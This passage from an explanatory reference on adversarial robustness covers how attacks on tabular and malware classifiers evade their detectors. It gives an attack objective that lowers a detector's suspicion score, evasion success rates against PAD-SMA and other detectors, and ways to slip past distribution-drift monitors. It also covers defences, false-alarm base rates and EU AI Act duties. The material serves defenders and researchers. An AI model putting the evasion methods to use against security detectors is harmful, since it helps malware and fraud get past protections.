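The search is quick for one column but slow for many. With 10,000 yes-or-no features and up to five changes, it may have to cover more than 800 quadrillion records. Defenders therefore can't use the classifier from the proof, but they can use the proof to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. One image detector supposedly withstood 75% of attacks at a distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier that withstands 75% at 1.45, where the best one at the time managed 30%. Of the 14 published image detectors that Tramèr checked, 12 implied a classifier far better than any known. Tramèr thought the claims about these detectors were more likely to be wrong than to reflect an unnoticed breakthrough, since most of the developers had never tested an adaptive attack.

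### Does this apply to tables?

An attacker who alters a table row can make fewer valid changes than one who alters an image, which may favour the defender. These limits don't invalidate the proof, because the search can skip impossible records. The proof also works for any distance metric, including the number of changed fields, so if a detector withstands ten changed fields, a slow classifier can be built that withstands five.

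Tramèr's check fails if distance is measured by what the alteration costs the attacker. Its search relies on the distance between the original and altered records being the same in both directions. In Kireev and colleagues' framework it may not be, since raising a value can cost more than lowering it. The check also needs a record of how well the best classifiers do at each distance. Image researchers have one, but researchers who work with tables don't even agree on which distance to use. For tables, it is more informative to attack the detectors directly.

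### Informed attacks on malware detectors

The most thorough test of this kind on security data comes from Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*. Each row in their data describes an Android app with 10,000 columns of zeros and ones, which record whether the app has a certain permission or calls a certain function. The attack minimises the number of changed columns plus the sum

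$$\max(\varphi_1 - \varphi_0,\ -\kappa_1) + C \max(\psi - \tau,\ -\kappa_2).$$

Here $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_0$ are the malware model's scores for "malicious" and "harmless", $\psi$ is the detector's suspicion score, and $\tau$ is its alarm threshold. The first term falls as the model rates the app more harmless, and the second falls as the detector's suspicion score drops. The attack adjusts the weight $C$ until both conditions hold, and the constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set a safety margin for each. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector leaves out the second term.

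The table gives the share of 3,104 malicious apps that got past both the model and the detector.

| Detector | Attacker ignores it | Attacker knows it, up to 10 changes | Attacker knows it, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 91.8% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Analysis of the model's layers (DLA) | 94.2% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Extra class for manipulated apps (DNN+) | 61.4% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Separate network (ICNN) | 97.9% | 94.8% | 100% |
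| PAD-SMA | 3.3% | 36.3% | 94.6% |

The first four detectors failed even when the attacker ignored them, mainly because changing four columns was usually enough to fool the model. In PAD-SMA, both the malware model and the detector were trained on altered apps. PAD-SMA stopped nearly all attackers who ignored the detector, but hardly any who knew the detector and could alter an app as much as they liked.

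The results in the last column are less surprising given that an attacker who can change every value in an app's row could copy the row of a harmless app, and no detector can flag that row without also flagging the harmless app. Real malware still has to work, which limits the changes an attacker can make. When the developers of PAD-SMA rebuilt real apps from altered rows for their own attacks, 58 to 68 of the 80-odd apps they could install in each sample still behaved as before.

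Against attacks that made up to ten changes, PAD-SMA did worse than a model with adversarial training and no detector. Only 23.3% of the attacks deceived that model. This fits Tramèr's conclusion that letting a model raise an alarm adds little robustness.

PAD-SMA had already passed an adaptive test. In *PAD* (2023), its developers attacked it with full knowledge of the detector, and no gradient attack succeeded on more than 17% of the apps in the same dataset. The one serious weakness was mimicry, which adds features from up to 30 harmless apps and succeeded on 46%. Some of the difference from the 2025 results comes from the stronger attacks used in 2025. PGD with an $L_2$ distance succeeded on 4% of the apps in 2023 and 80% in 2025. The later test ran for 10,000 steps instead of 200. It also converted fractions to zeros and ones more effectively, by rounding the largest changes first and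 stopping as soon as the model gave the wrong answer. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, this rounding method raised the success rate against PAD-SMA from 8% to 37%.

Rashid and Such report a better result for MalProtect, which looks for suspicious sequences of queries. Their attacker knew exactly how much each warning sign counts and tried to make every query look normal and different from the others. The attacker's success rate didn't rise significantly. But this was only one attack, designed by the people who built the defence, as in the 2023 test of PAD-SMA.

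No comparable test seems to exist for detectors of altered payments, loan applications or patient records. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi suggest trying their attack next on fraud detection and network intrusion detection. In 2024, Ennaji and colleagues found that only a few studies of network intrusion detectors considered adversarial attacks.

### A hundred manipulated records in a million

Even if no attacker knew about the detector, false alarms could far outnumber correct alerts because manipulated inputs are rare. Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 transactions a day, of which 100 are manipulated, and its detector catches 90% of the manipulated transactions but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It would catch 90 of the 100 manipulated transactions and flag 49,995 of the 999,900 honest ones. Analysts would get 50,085 alerts a day, of which about 0.18% would be correct.

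The retailer's analysts described earlier took 51 seconds per case when they could see the model's score. At that speed, one day's alerts would take about 710 hours, or the working day of 89 people. A team that can read 500 alerts a day needs a much lower false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | False alarms | All alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 50,085 | 0.18% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
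| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8% |
| 0.041% | 410 | 500 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 190 | 47% |

The 90 correct alerts leave room for at most 410 false ones, a false alarm rate of 0.041%. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%, which is stricter than most tests in this field but still 24 times the rate this team can handle.

The table also assumes that the detector keeps catching 90% as its threshold rises, which no real detector would do. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for the heart traces, a detector that catches 90% at a false alarm rate of 5% would catch only about 35% at the setting that produces 500 alerts. The analysts would get 35 correct alerts and 465 false ones, and they might well dismiss some of the correct ones.

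Small tests can't show that a detector meets this standard. Even a test with no false alarms needs about 7,300 honest records to establish with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.041%. The whole Twitter dataset in Itzhakev and colleagues' tests is smaller than that. The AMIDES test, with 74.4 million harmless events, is the clear exception.

Nobody knows how many manipulated records a bank or hospital receives, so the figure of 100 is an assumption. At the original settings, 1.8% of the alerts would be correct if there were 1,000 manipulated records instead.

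Monitors that look at the data as a whole can also miss attacks because they are rare. Many companies compare the distribution of their model's scores from one period to the next to detect changes in the data. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between two periods in the share of scores below any given value. Manipulating 100 of 1,000,000 records can change this statistic by at most 0.0001. Two ordinary days with a million transactions each can easily differ by 0.001 by chance.

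In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) tried to evade such monitors using data on Windows programs. They compared the scores of malicious programs before and after altering all of them. An attack that also minimised the $L_2$ distance lowered the statistic from 0.018 to 0.012, and no monitor raised an alarm. But a statistic of 0.012 means that at most an additional 1.2% of the programs can have passed as harmless. The attack went unnoticed largely because it achieved so little. Larger changes deceived the model more often but were also easier to notice. A successful attack on a few programs among many unaltered ones would be harder for a monitor to detect.

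### Ways to get fewer and better alerts

One option is to combine detectors and raise an alarm only if all of them agree. If their errors were independent, two detectors with the rates above would produce about 2,580 alerts, and three would produce about 200, of which 73 would be correct. But their errors probably aren't independent, because a customer who makes an unusual but honest purchase is likely to look unusual to every detector. An informed attacker can also add a term for each detector to the attack, as Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did for one. *Adversarial Attacks Detection Method for Tabular Data* recommends combining detectors that work in different ways, so that evading all of them is harder, but doesn't test this. The best evidence for combining detectors is MalProtect, which combines several warning signs.

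Checking values against an independent source can work even if the attacker knows how the check works. An applicant who misstates their income would have to alter what their employer or tax office reports too. Such a check can also filter a detector's alerts. Suppose an automatic lookup finds a mismatch for 80% of manipulated records and 1% of honest ones, whose entries may be out of date. It would cut the 50,085 alerts to about 572, including 72 correct ones, which is close to what the team can read. These two rates are invented, and measurements of real ones are hard to find. *FraudBench* offers indirect evidence, since the attack on online payments almost stopped working once the attacker couldn't change certain fields. Simonetto and colleagues cite research with a major bank suggesting that manual checks could stop some attacks, but they don't say how many.

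A digital signature protects a value after its source has recorded it. The laboratory's analyser signs each result with a secret key, and the hospital's software checks the signature before the result reaches the model. A plain hash stored in the same database would be weaker, because a clerk who changes the result could also compute a new hash. Signature checks should raise almost no false alarms, so the rarity of tampering matters much less. But a signature doesn't help when the value was false from the start, and neither do the hashes that Finlayson and colleagues suggest. None of the detection studies described here measured what signatures would prevent in practice.

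The last option is to delay the decision on suspicious records. In Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's tests, PAD-SMA could set apps aside for later analysis instead of calling them malicious. When the attacker did not account for the detector, PAD-SMA set aside 97% of the altered apps that had deceived the model. It also set aside 4.6% of the unaltered apps, which in a stream of a million records would leave about 46,000 to decide later. Delay helps more when the missing information arrives anyway, for example when a cardholder reports a payment or a laboratory repeats a test. It also slows attacks such as FRAUD-RLA, which learn from whether each payment goes through.

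### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their results. It calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks "where appropriate", and names adversarial examples and data poisoning. It sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate.

Whether the duty applies depends on what the system is for. The Act lists models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud, so it would normally cover the loan model in this reference's first example but not a bank's card-fraud model. Models that price life and health insurance or decide which emergency patients to treat first are also listed. Other clinical models are high-risk if they are medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. An intrusion detector usually isn't high-risk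 because, under the Act's recitals, components used only for cybersecurity aren't safety components of critical infrastructure.

These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.
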